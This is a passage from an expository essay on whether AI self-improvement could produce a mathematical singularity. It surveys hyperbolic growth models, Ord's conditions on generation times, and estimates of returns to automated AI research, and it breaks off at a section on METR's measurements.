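| t = 30 | about 1 billion | t = 26.7 | a thousandth of a millimetre |

The bend always appears a little over three doublings before the right-hand edge. Someone who plots the past at t = 10 sees a near-vertical rise at the end of the curve. Someone who does the same at t = 20 sees a new rise there, and the old one now looks flat. Philip Winston drew a series of graphs like this, which Kelly added to his essay. The bend shows that the quantity is growing quickly compared with its past, but not whether the current year is special.

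Kurzweil (2006), *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the internet's growth from 10 million to 80 million looked the same on a logarithmic chart but changed the world.

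This reply works when something outside the curve sets the threshold. Kurzweil's book gives the example of lily pads that double until they cover a lake and kill the fish. Seven doublings before the end, they cover less than 1 per cent of it. Because the lake has a fixed size, it fills on a definite date, however the graph is plotted. Likewise, a steady exponential could have a definite moment when AI can do most research jobs, but it has no moment when the curve goes vertical.

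### Felten's case against a literal singularity

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten objected on mathematical grounds, saying he knew of no theoretical reason to expect the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero. He argued that exponential growth is common and that computers are remarkable only for how fast theirs has been. By his count, their speed and capacity doubled about 33 times in fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. He thought that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially, and that even growth that fast need not reach infinity.

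Felten was right about the last point but too hasty about the one before it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the human population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, and that almost every measure of human output had accelerated over the long run. Kremer's model provides a theory of why. Christiano agreed that growth can't speed up forever, but asked whether the economy has room to reach 10 or 100 per cent growth a year. He thought most people would call that a singularity, although an economy growing by 100 per cent every year would still be growing only exponentially. Felten's argument therefore refutes the literal claim about infinity, but leaves open whether growth will be fast enough to transform the world.

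### A hyperbola fitted to AI in 2026

An analyst can guarantee a date for infinity by choosing a curve that must reach infinity at a finite time, such as a hyperbola. Pedersen (2026) did this half as a joke in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, with a countdown to the millisecond. He fitted the hyperbola k/(t* − t) + c to each of five measures of AI progress, with a separate k and c for each measure and the same date t* for all five.

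The choice of curve can determine the date of a predicted singularity. A plain exponential gives the values 1, 2 and 4 at t = 0, 1 and 2, but the hyperbola 12/(4 − t) − 2 also passes exactly through all three points. The hyperbola goes to infinity at t = 4, when the exponential has only reached 16. Fitting the same kind of hyperbola to the exponential's values at t = 10, 11 and 12 gives infinity at t = 14. The predicted singularity is always two doublings away from the last data point, much as it was for Kelly's observer in 1800.

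If the data lie along a straight line, the fit improves as t* moves later, because a short stretch of a hyperbola is almost straight when t* is far away. Pedersen ran into this when he fitted the five measures together. The best date was always the last one he had allowed the computer to try.

He then checked each measure separately for a date that fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the number of AI preprints about "emergent" behaviour (abilities that appear in a system unexpectedly) had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other four better: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, and the share of code that AI writes. The code series had only two data points, so a hyperbola with two adjustable constants was bound to fit it perfectly.

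When Pedersen removed the preprints, the date again jumped to the edge of the search range, and removing any other series changed nothing. A reader later found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond.

He concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The preprint count reasonably supports the claim about excitement, at least among researchers, but the claim about constant improvement doesn't follow from his data. MMLU scores can't rise above 100 per cent, so they have to flatten however good the models become. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth.

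## Solomonoff's argument that machine intelligence becomes infinite in four years

Ray Solomonoff, an American AI researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, derived a vertical asymptote without fitting a curve to history. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he did so by asking what happens when computers do the research that makes computers better. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement.

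In the best-known form of the argument, computer speed doubles every two years, because each doubling takes engineers about two years of work. One day, AI systems as good as those engineers take over. Their first doubling still takes two years, since they think at human speed. But then their computers are twice as fast, so they think twice as fast and do the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. In years, the times are

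2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computer speed has a vertical asymptote at the end of the fourth.

Ord credits this series to Solomonoff, but the 1985 article contains a different calculation. The series appears in a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which the philosopher David Chalmers quotes. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers calls the process a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since a machine could become faster without becoming cleverer. But the two could happen together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast as the last and also 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

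### What Solomonoff calculated

Solomonoff's article is about the number of researchers more than their speed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machines that do research. Spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper:

dc/dt = Rx

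d(log x)/dt = ac

The constant a is set so that a community of size 1 doubles the computing power per dollar every four years, which Solomonoff took as the normal pace. A community twice as large does it in two. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term outweighs the rest. The growth exponent is then 2, and the community grows hyperbolically.

The date of the asymptote depends on the budget. If a year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the whole human community, machine intelligence becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for much of the lost spending.

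Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would cost 100 million dollars in 2025. If a further ten million dollars were spent each year, the asymptote would come about 11 years later, in 2036. These estimates assumed that somebody had already worked out how to program the machines, and he thought the general theory needed for this could take from 1 to 50 years.

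Solomonoff did not believe that machine intelligence would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and he claimed only that the research community would reach at least 100 times its original size.

### Does each doubling take the same amount of work?

The four-year series assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking. When Yudkowsky put the argument to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the two-year figure needed a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that he had meant the scenario as an illustration, and that nothing justified extending the doublings forever. He also thought the scenario was too pessimistic in one respect, because it left out machines that become more intelligent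 as well as faster.

Hanson's second point, that research gets harder, is right. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Spread over twenty or so doublings, however, that is only about 15 per cent more work each time. If the machines' speed doubles while the work grows by 15 per cent, each doubling takes 58 per cent as long as the one before, and the total time is a little under five years instead of four. The total would be infinite only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last. So harder research doesn't refute the argument by itself, at least if thinking is all that research needs.

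### Moravec's threshold

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know how weak the feedback could be before the asymptote disappeared. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started with a strong version. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, and suppose that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed, so that V = e^W. People add to knowledge at a steady rate, which on its own produces Moore's law. Computers add to it in proportion to their speed. In suitable units,

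dW/dt = 1 + V

where the 1 stands for the people. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, the equation gives the following countdown.

| Research by machines, compared with people | Current doubling time of computer speed | Time left before the asymptote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 23.8 months | 13 years |
| 10 per cent | 21.8 months | 7 years |
| Equal | 12 months | 2 years |
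| 10 times as much | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |
| 100 times as much | 7 days | 10 days |

Seven years before the end, the doubling time has fallen by only two months, and an observer would probably see just Moore's law. Once machines match people, the last stage takes two years, which is quicker than in the four-year series. This is partly because people keep working and partly because every small gain in speed helps immediately in this equation, whereas in the series the machines have to wait until a doubling is complete.

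Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because some discoveries make others obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker rules. The curve still had a vertical asymptote when V grew only as e^√W or W², but V = W gave an exponential curve with no vertical asymptote.

In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) explored the gap between W and W². All powers above 1 produce an asymptote. He found only a narrow range of rules between those powers and the plain exponential, all of which use logarithms. One of these rules gives double-exponential growth, but squaring its logarithm brings the asymptote back.

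Suppose that designing each generation of machines takes the same amount of thinking, and that the first takes two years. If the nth generation thinks n times as fast as the first, the total time in years is 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit. The thousandth generation is finished after about 15 years, and the millionth after about 29. If the nth generation thinks n² times as fast, the total is 3.3 years. The dividing line between finite and infinite totals, as Ord reports Moravec's result, is a speed-up of n × log n × log log n and so on, which grows only slightly faster than n.

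In a message quoted by Hanson (1999), the cryptographer Hal Finney objected to equations like these. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns diminish and a growing number of computers is hard to coordinate. Moravec's weaker rules partly address this objection, since they show that the feedback can be much weaker and still produce an asymptote, but his equations don't include any time for building anything.

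### The blow-up condition

The test from the first section covers all these equations: there is an asymptote if the times taken by every small gain in A add up to a finite total. In August 2026, Ord wrote this as an integral. If A grows at a speed f(A), where f can be almost any rule, a gain of dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

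Ord's blow-up condition is that this integral converges to a finite value. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero, because otherwise A would stop growing.

For f(A) = A²/10 and a starting level of 1, the integral is 10, so the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) has its vertical asymptote at t = 10. For f(A) = A/10, every tenfold increase takes about 23 units of time. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many of these increases, so the total time is infinite and the exponential has no vertical asymptote.

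Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same integral to look for conditions that rule out an asymptote. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre's power supply limits how much computing it can do. Memory and communication have limits too. If such limits keep the speed of improvement below a fixed maximum, every unit of gain takes at least a certain time, and the integral is infinite. They propose that operators could also impose a maximum, for example with power caps or with tests that a system must pass before its developers improve it further.

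### Why improvement in steps changes the result

In a differential equation, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one. AI development moves in larger steps, because a company may train a model for months, and the model can't help build its successor until it works. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Steps that short are negligible, but steps of several months matter.

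A rule that adds A² to A at every step, starting from 2, gives 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version reaches infinity halfway through the first step, but the stepwise version always stays finite, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps of equal length fit before any date.

The growth rate of a chain reaction depends heavily on the time between generations. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which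 fission releases immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this difference, and so had time to shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

Ord proves that when steps vary in length, growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up without bound.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many steps finish before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total. A vertical asymptote therefore requires that the generation times have a finite total and that the gains add up without limit. These two conditions are also sufficient. Because the gains add up without limit, some step carries A past any given level. Because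 all the steps together take a finite time, that step finishes before a fixed date that is the same for every level. A therefore passes every level before that date, which is what a vertical asymptote requires.

A process that narrowly fails one condition has no asymptote, however easily it meets the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it is a 620-digit number after four steps and about two units of time, but the generation times have no finite sum, so there is no asymptote. In his opposite example, the nth step takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches an asymptote after about 100 units of time. One unit before then, it has gone through about 10^200 steps, but A has risen by only about 460. Most people would be far more worried by the first process, even though it has no asymptote.

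The theorem also shows why a shrinking doubling time is not enough to make capability infinite in a finite time. If a system squares its capability every month, going from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, its doubling time halves each month. Its capability is still finite at every date, because each step always takes a month. Once Ord adds steps to the model, growth that is super-exponential but always finite becomes the normal case.

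Solomonoff's four-year argument passes Ord's test mathematically, since its generation times of 2 years, 1 year, ½ year and so on have a finite sum. But factories could not keep to this schedule for long. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes the machines would have to design a chip, re-equip a plant, make the chips and move themselves onto them. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can speed up physical work such as chip manufacturing without limit, and that digital researchers would still have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

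### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as finding a successor to the extreme ultraviolet light used to print the most advanced chips. Others take months, such as developing better methods for a model's main training run. An AI system could rewrite its own scaffold, the software that organises its work and connects it to tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

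Suppose that doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as in the four-year series, but that none can take less than a month.

| Month | Speed with a one-month floor | Speed without a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | 64 | asymptote |
| 59.5 | 262,144 | no value |

The first five doublings take 46.5 months. Each later doubling takes a month, so the eighteenth is complete after 59.5 months. At month 48 the machines are 64 times as fast as at the start, not infinitely fast. From then on their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 every year.

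The minimum doubling time greatly affects the result. If no doubling could take less than six months, the eighteenth would come after 11 years instead of five. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

### The phases Ord expects

If each trip around the loop improves A by a constant factor and the generation time has a floor, the explosion has distinct phases. At first A grows exponentially at human speed, because people do the research. As AI does more of the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some limit.

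If each loop adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth after the climb is linear.

The phases resemble Hanson's history of one exponential replacing another, but Hanson found his jumps in economic data, while Ord derives a single transition from the time that research takes. This is more a plausible scenario than a forecast, because nobody has yet measured how far generation times can fall.

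### Ceilings on intelligence

Ord argues that an intelligence explosion might well level off far below the limits of intelligence itself. Writers on the subject often assume that it would stop only at those limits, and so picture its result as a perfect reasoner. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a bad enough position, and would struggle to predict chaotic systems.

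One lower ceiling is the supply of energy and matter. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and the territory of a civilisation that spreads to the others grows only as the cube of time, much more slowly than an exponential. Technology could impose an even lower ceiling. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design running on the same chips. The training data may also lack knowledge that people never write down. Or the first system in the chain may have a flaw that stops progress before it gets near any of these limits.

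Genewein and colleagues add what they call the evaluation problem. To improve a system, its developers need to know whether a change has made it better. Nobody has a fast, detailed way to measure general intelligence above the human level, and without one, self-improvement could stall or even make systems worse. AI might help build such tests. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this and other obstacles would stop progress for years or only slow it down.

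A ceiling rules out infinity but may be very high. As Chalmers argues, human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of information processing, so machines that reached those limits would still far surpass people. In the example with the one-month floor, a ceiling at a million times the starting speed would have little effect for almost five years.

### What a growth record can't settle

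Ord warns that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out that growth is heading for an asymptote.

Two AI systems could both improve at a speed of A² until A reaches 1,000, after which one continues at A² and the other slows to A. Their records up to 1,000 would be identical, but only the first would have a vertical asymptote. A system could also grow exponentially until A reached a million and then switch to A², which would give it an asymptote that its earlier record didn't show. Whether a system has an asymptote depends on the total time it takes to pass through every level of A, all the way to infinity, so it can't be determined from any finite stretch of the record.

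This is a problem for one part of the programme that Jafari and colleagues propose, in which operators would estimate the growth exponent from their own records and use it to certify that a system is safe. An exponent below 1 is some evidence against an explosion, and Ord agrees that one above 1 is some evidence for it, but the exponent could change at the next level of capability. A power cap does not have this weakness, provided it limits the speed of improvement at every level.

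Ord would also look at whether the exponent is rising and how quickly and how far generation times could fall. Even then, measurements of AI are rough, while the mathematical outcome can depend on a tiny difference near the threshold, such as that between generation times of 1/n and 1/n^1.01.

He also warns that self-improvement could be dangerous even without an asymptote. If AI made research permanently ten times as fast, exponential progress would still be exponential, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A company six months behind the leader would be as far behind as one that trailed by five years before the speedup. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability, unless their own work sped up too.

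Solomonoff had worried about the same thing. He asked his readers to imagine that relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space rockets, the hydrogen bomb, lasers and digital computers had arrived in one year, which is roughly what he expected from a research community 100 times as large. He added that people had had decades to decide what to do with nuclear energy and had not done very well.

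## The model in which AI researchers improve AI software

In Solomonoff's equations, a research community of a given size takes the same time to double computing power, however good the computers already are. Since 2025, several forecasters have used a model in which each discovery is harder than the last. In their model, the feedback comes from AI improving software rather than chips, because an AI company can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns, while a better chip has to be made in a factory.

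### Jones's equation for ideas

The model comes from economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The power λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is usually lower. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent.

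The power β measures how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 32 per cent longer than the one before.

A fixed research community can't keep technology growing exponentially, let alone faster, because its growth exponent is only 1 − β. Jones attributed the exponential growth of real technology to exponential population growth. If the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, technology eventually grows by about 3 per cent a year with these values of λ and β.

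### Replacing people with copies of a program

Now suppose that AI systems can do AI research as well as people can. The number of researchers then depends on how many copies of the system a company can run. Let C be the company's computing power, usually called compute, and let A now stand for the efficiency of its software, meaning how much research each unit of compute can do. The amount of AI labour is

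L = CA

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays the same, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the growth equation from the first section with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth has a vertical asymptote if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ because it adds researchers, and divides it by 2^β because it uses up easy ideas. Buying more chips makes everything happen sooner, but doesn't change p if the number of chips then stays constant.

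The table compares two cases to an exponential. All three have k = 1 and a starting level of 1. The first column of results could come from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, and the last from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

| t | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | asymptote |

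The two systems take almost the same time to double at first, 0.74 units for the slower one and 0.65 for the faster. By t = 5, however, the slower system has improved 32-fold and the faster one has gone to infinity.

### What the estimates measure

Researchers can measure software efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system has fallen about threefold a year, so efficiency has doubled every seven or eight months. A more recent estimate for modern AI models is a fall of about sixfold a year.

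To find out whether such progress could sustain itself, researchers compare it with the growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a quantity r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. This r is not the growth exponent p, although Ord uses the same letter for that. In Jones's equation, under steady growth,

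r = λ / β

Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is 1.1.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an r of about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. The two estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither kind of software does AI research. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence was good enough to treat an accelerating loop as a real possibility, even without new chips.

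In *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the image-recognition figure. They raise it because better software also makes AI systems more capable, then lower it because experimental compute, which grew in the past, would stop growing and returns might fall. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, p is 1.1 at the central estimate, 0.1 at the low end and 1.43 at the high end, so the range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that explodes.

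Davidson and Houlden also estimate that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. They draw values at random from these ranges and from a range for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They conclude that, once AI research is automated, there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth.

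Those years count all recent progress, in both chips and software, although only the software improves in the scenario. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the two together have grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain.

Much of the 60 per cent may depend little on an asymptote. If the initial speed-up cuts the doubling time of software efficiency to one month, and we ignore limits and delays, the next twelve months would look like this:

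| Growth exponent p | Gain in efficiency after a year | Equivalent at tenfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | about 500-fold | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 4,096-fold | 3.6 years |
| 1.1 | about 12-million-fold | 7 years |

Even the loop that slows down delivers almost three years of progress in one year. With p = 1.1, the asymptote comes after about 15 months. The size of the initial speed-up, which is also a guess, therefore matters as much as whether p is above 1, at least for the first few months.

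A reader of the LessWrong version of the paper complained that its formal presentation hid how much was guesswork. Davidson largely accepted this about his estimate of the limits of software, which he had based on interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's. He agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range he had used, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

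Better statistics alone also won't separate λ from β. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. An intelligence explosion would break that steady pattern, because the number of researchers would suddenly jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists still need to measure.

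### Feedback from chips and money

The model so far holds the stock of chips fixed, which leaves out two sources of feedback. AI could help design better chips, and AI companies could spend their higher revenue on more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several kinds of research, in which progress in each can help the others.

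In this model, growth becomes super-exponential if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. No single field has to meet that condition. For example, software research could have a p below 1 by itself and still be part of an explosion, because it speeds up chip design, which supplies more compute for software research.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which all software research is automated but just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In this model, then, AI would not have to run chip factories or laboratories by itself to bring about a singularity. But like Solomonoff's dates, the six-year estimate comes from equations that let growth become arbitrarily fast.

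The financial part of the loop is hard to sustain alone. Jafari and colleagues consider a company that reinvests its profits while its equipment wears out and deployment costs money. Its capital can reach infinity only if the company starts above a certain size and doubling its capital more than doubles its earnings. Rising revenue matters more as a supplement to the other feedback than on its own.

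### Experiments need chips too

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research requires computing power as well as thinking. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a million extra researchers without extra chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Adding experiments to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that research depends on both labour and experimental compute, with labour having a share a of the importance and experiments the rest. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, the growth exponent becomes

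p = 1 + aλ − β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p was 1.2 when research depended only on labour. It falls to 1 if experiments account for a third of the importance, and to 0.9 if they account for half. If every discovery required a certain number of experiments, and no amount of thought could replace them, additional researchers would eventually make no difference, and p would fall to 1 − β, or 0.6, as in Jones's equation with a fixed number of people.

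A reasonable reply is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a company can train a model of a given quality with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments at that quality, and in the best case p goes back to 1.2. More capable AI researchers might also choose experiments better and learn more from each. This reply is weaker for discoveries that only show up in the largest models, because experiments on those models use most of a company's chips however efficient its software becomes.

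Past data can't easily settle the matter, because the numbers of experiments and researchers grew together. Genewein and colleagues note that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, while software efficiency also improved quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers in the estimates of r may have come from the added compute.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This result is a good answer to bottlenecks in jobs that people still do, but it helps less with a shortage of chips over a few months, the period that matters most for a software explosion.

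### A better algorithm has to become a better model

The equation also assumes that each improvement helps immediately. Some do. If a company finds a way to run an existing model with half the compute, it can run twice as many copies the same day. But an improvement in how models learn helps only after the company trains a new model with it.

A company could use some of its gains to shorten its training runs. If it makes training 16 times as efficient, it could put the whole gain into a much better model and train for the usual 90 days, or put only a fourfold gain into the model and finish in about 22 days. So retraining doesn't put a fixed minimum on the length of a cycle, but shortening the cycle uses up progress that the equation has already counted as extra research. By Ord's theorem, an asymptote would require the cycles to keep shrinking towards zero.

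Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how far a delay can hold the process back. Suppose that a small gain in capability leads, after one development cycle of length τ, to a gain R times as large. However much research the company does, that extra capability can't grow faster than at the rate

(ln R) / τ

With R = 1.5 and a cycle of six months, doubling takes at least ten months. Halving the cycle to three months cuts that minimum to five. Beyond a certain point, a company can speed up progress more by shortening the cycle than by adding researchers.

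### Thorstad and falling returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that growth would stay explosive for long. He argues that a claim of sustained accelerating growth needs unusually strong evidence, which the usual arguments don't supply. Good ideas get harder to find, and a process with many parts is likely to hit a bottleneck in at least one of them. He also points out that in tasks such as playing chess or forecasting the weather, exponential growth in computing power has typically produced only linear improvement.

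His first point applies well to β. The model treats β as a constant, but it could rise above λ as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

The point about linear improvement is less damaging to this model. The equation requires that doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which is nearly true by definition because the copies don't have to be any cleverer. If research depended instead on an ability that rose only with the logarithm of A, the objection would be decisive, because the speed would grow as (log A)^λ A^(1−β), which is slower than exponential growth requires for any β above zero.

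Even if Thorstad is right about the long run, a short explosion could still be important. If growth stayed hyperbolic from AI that matches human researchers to AI a million times as efficient, the episode would be extraordinary even if growth slowed afterward.

### More researchers or better ones

Ord objects instead that the model leaves out intelligence. The model's variable A measures how much work a chip can do, so an asymptote in A means an unlimited number of researchers as good as today's best people. He calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion.

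He treats it as a rough lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. He seems right about their options, but the estimated speed may still be too high. Copies of one program are likely to share its blind spots, so a million of them may duplicate more effort than a million different people would, which would make λ smaller than the human record suggests. But copies can also share everything they learn, which would raise λ. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for such a workforce, and p depends directly on it.

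### A loop that amplifies and then dies down

Burtsev's model allows the difficulty of research to change along the way, and so it can describe an explosion that starts and then stops. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where the reproduction number is the average number of people that each patient infects. For AI research he defines

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability raises research productivity. (This a is unrelated to the share of labour above.) χ is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, human review and the other steps between an idea and a working successor. The difficulty term σ is the rate at which progress gets harder as capability rises. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and to a smaller one if R is below 1.

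In the software model, where a is λ and σ is β, R is Davidson and Houlden's r multiplied by χ. This makes their central estimate of 1.2 for r look precarious. R would be 0.96 if a fifth of the benefit were lost, for example because people can't check the AI systems' work fast enough.

Burtsev then assumes that the current approach to AI has a limit, and that research gets harder without bound as capability approaches that limit. If the feedback from capability to research stays finite, R must fall below 1 before capability reaches the limit. He calls the remaining room for improvement the runway.

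The example below uses his difficulty formula, σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the runway already used. It assumes constant feedback, with χa = 6, and no delays.

| Runway used | Reproduction number R | Speed of progress, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| One third | 2 | 3.3 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 6.1 |
| 80 per cent | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 90 per cent | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 95 per cent | 0.15 | 0.7 |

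Progress speeds up for the first two thirds of the runway and is fastest when R falls to 1. After that the loop no longer accelerates progress, which slows but stays faster than at the start until more than 90 per cent of the runway is gone. An observer who saw the speed at the 80 per cent mark could easily think the explosion was still under way.

The reverse mistake is possible at the beginning, because when R first rises above 1, the extra gains grow very slowly and the change looks like an ordinary speed-up. Rapid progress does not show that R is above 1 either, since a company can also move faster by hiring people and buying chips. Burtsev therefore wants researchers to measure the feedback and the difficulty directly, over several generations of models, rather than the slope of benchmark scores.

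The limit in this model applies to a single approach to AI. A new architecture or scientific discovery could lengthen the runway or strengthen the feedback, and R could rise above 1 again. No one knows how long the present approach's runway is, and Burtsev chose his numbers to compare possible patterns, not to forecast dates.

He also shows that companies can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none has one alone. Suppose each gain at one of two companies leads to further gains 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each company's own reproduction number is 0.7, so its gains would die down in isolation, but the pair's is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so their combined gains grow. A company that measures only its own research could therefore correctly find no such loop there and still be part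 of one.

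## METR's measurements of AI progress in 2026

Researchers measure how quickly AI systems improve, although nobody has directly measured the growth exponent of AI research. The most widely discussed measurements of this improvement come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In November 2026 it published two reports, one on publicly available models and one on whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The second report led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner.

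### How METR computes a time horizon

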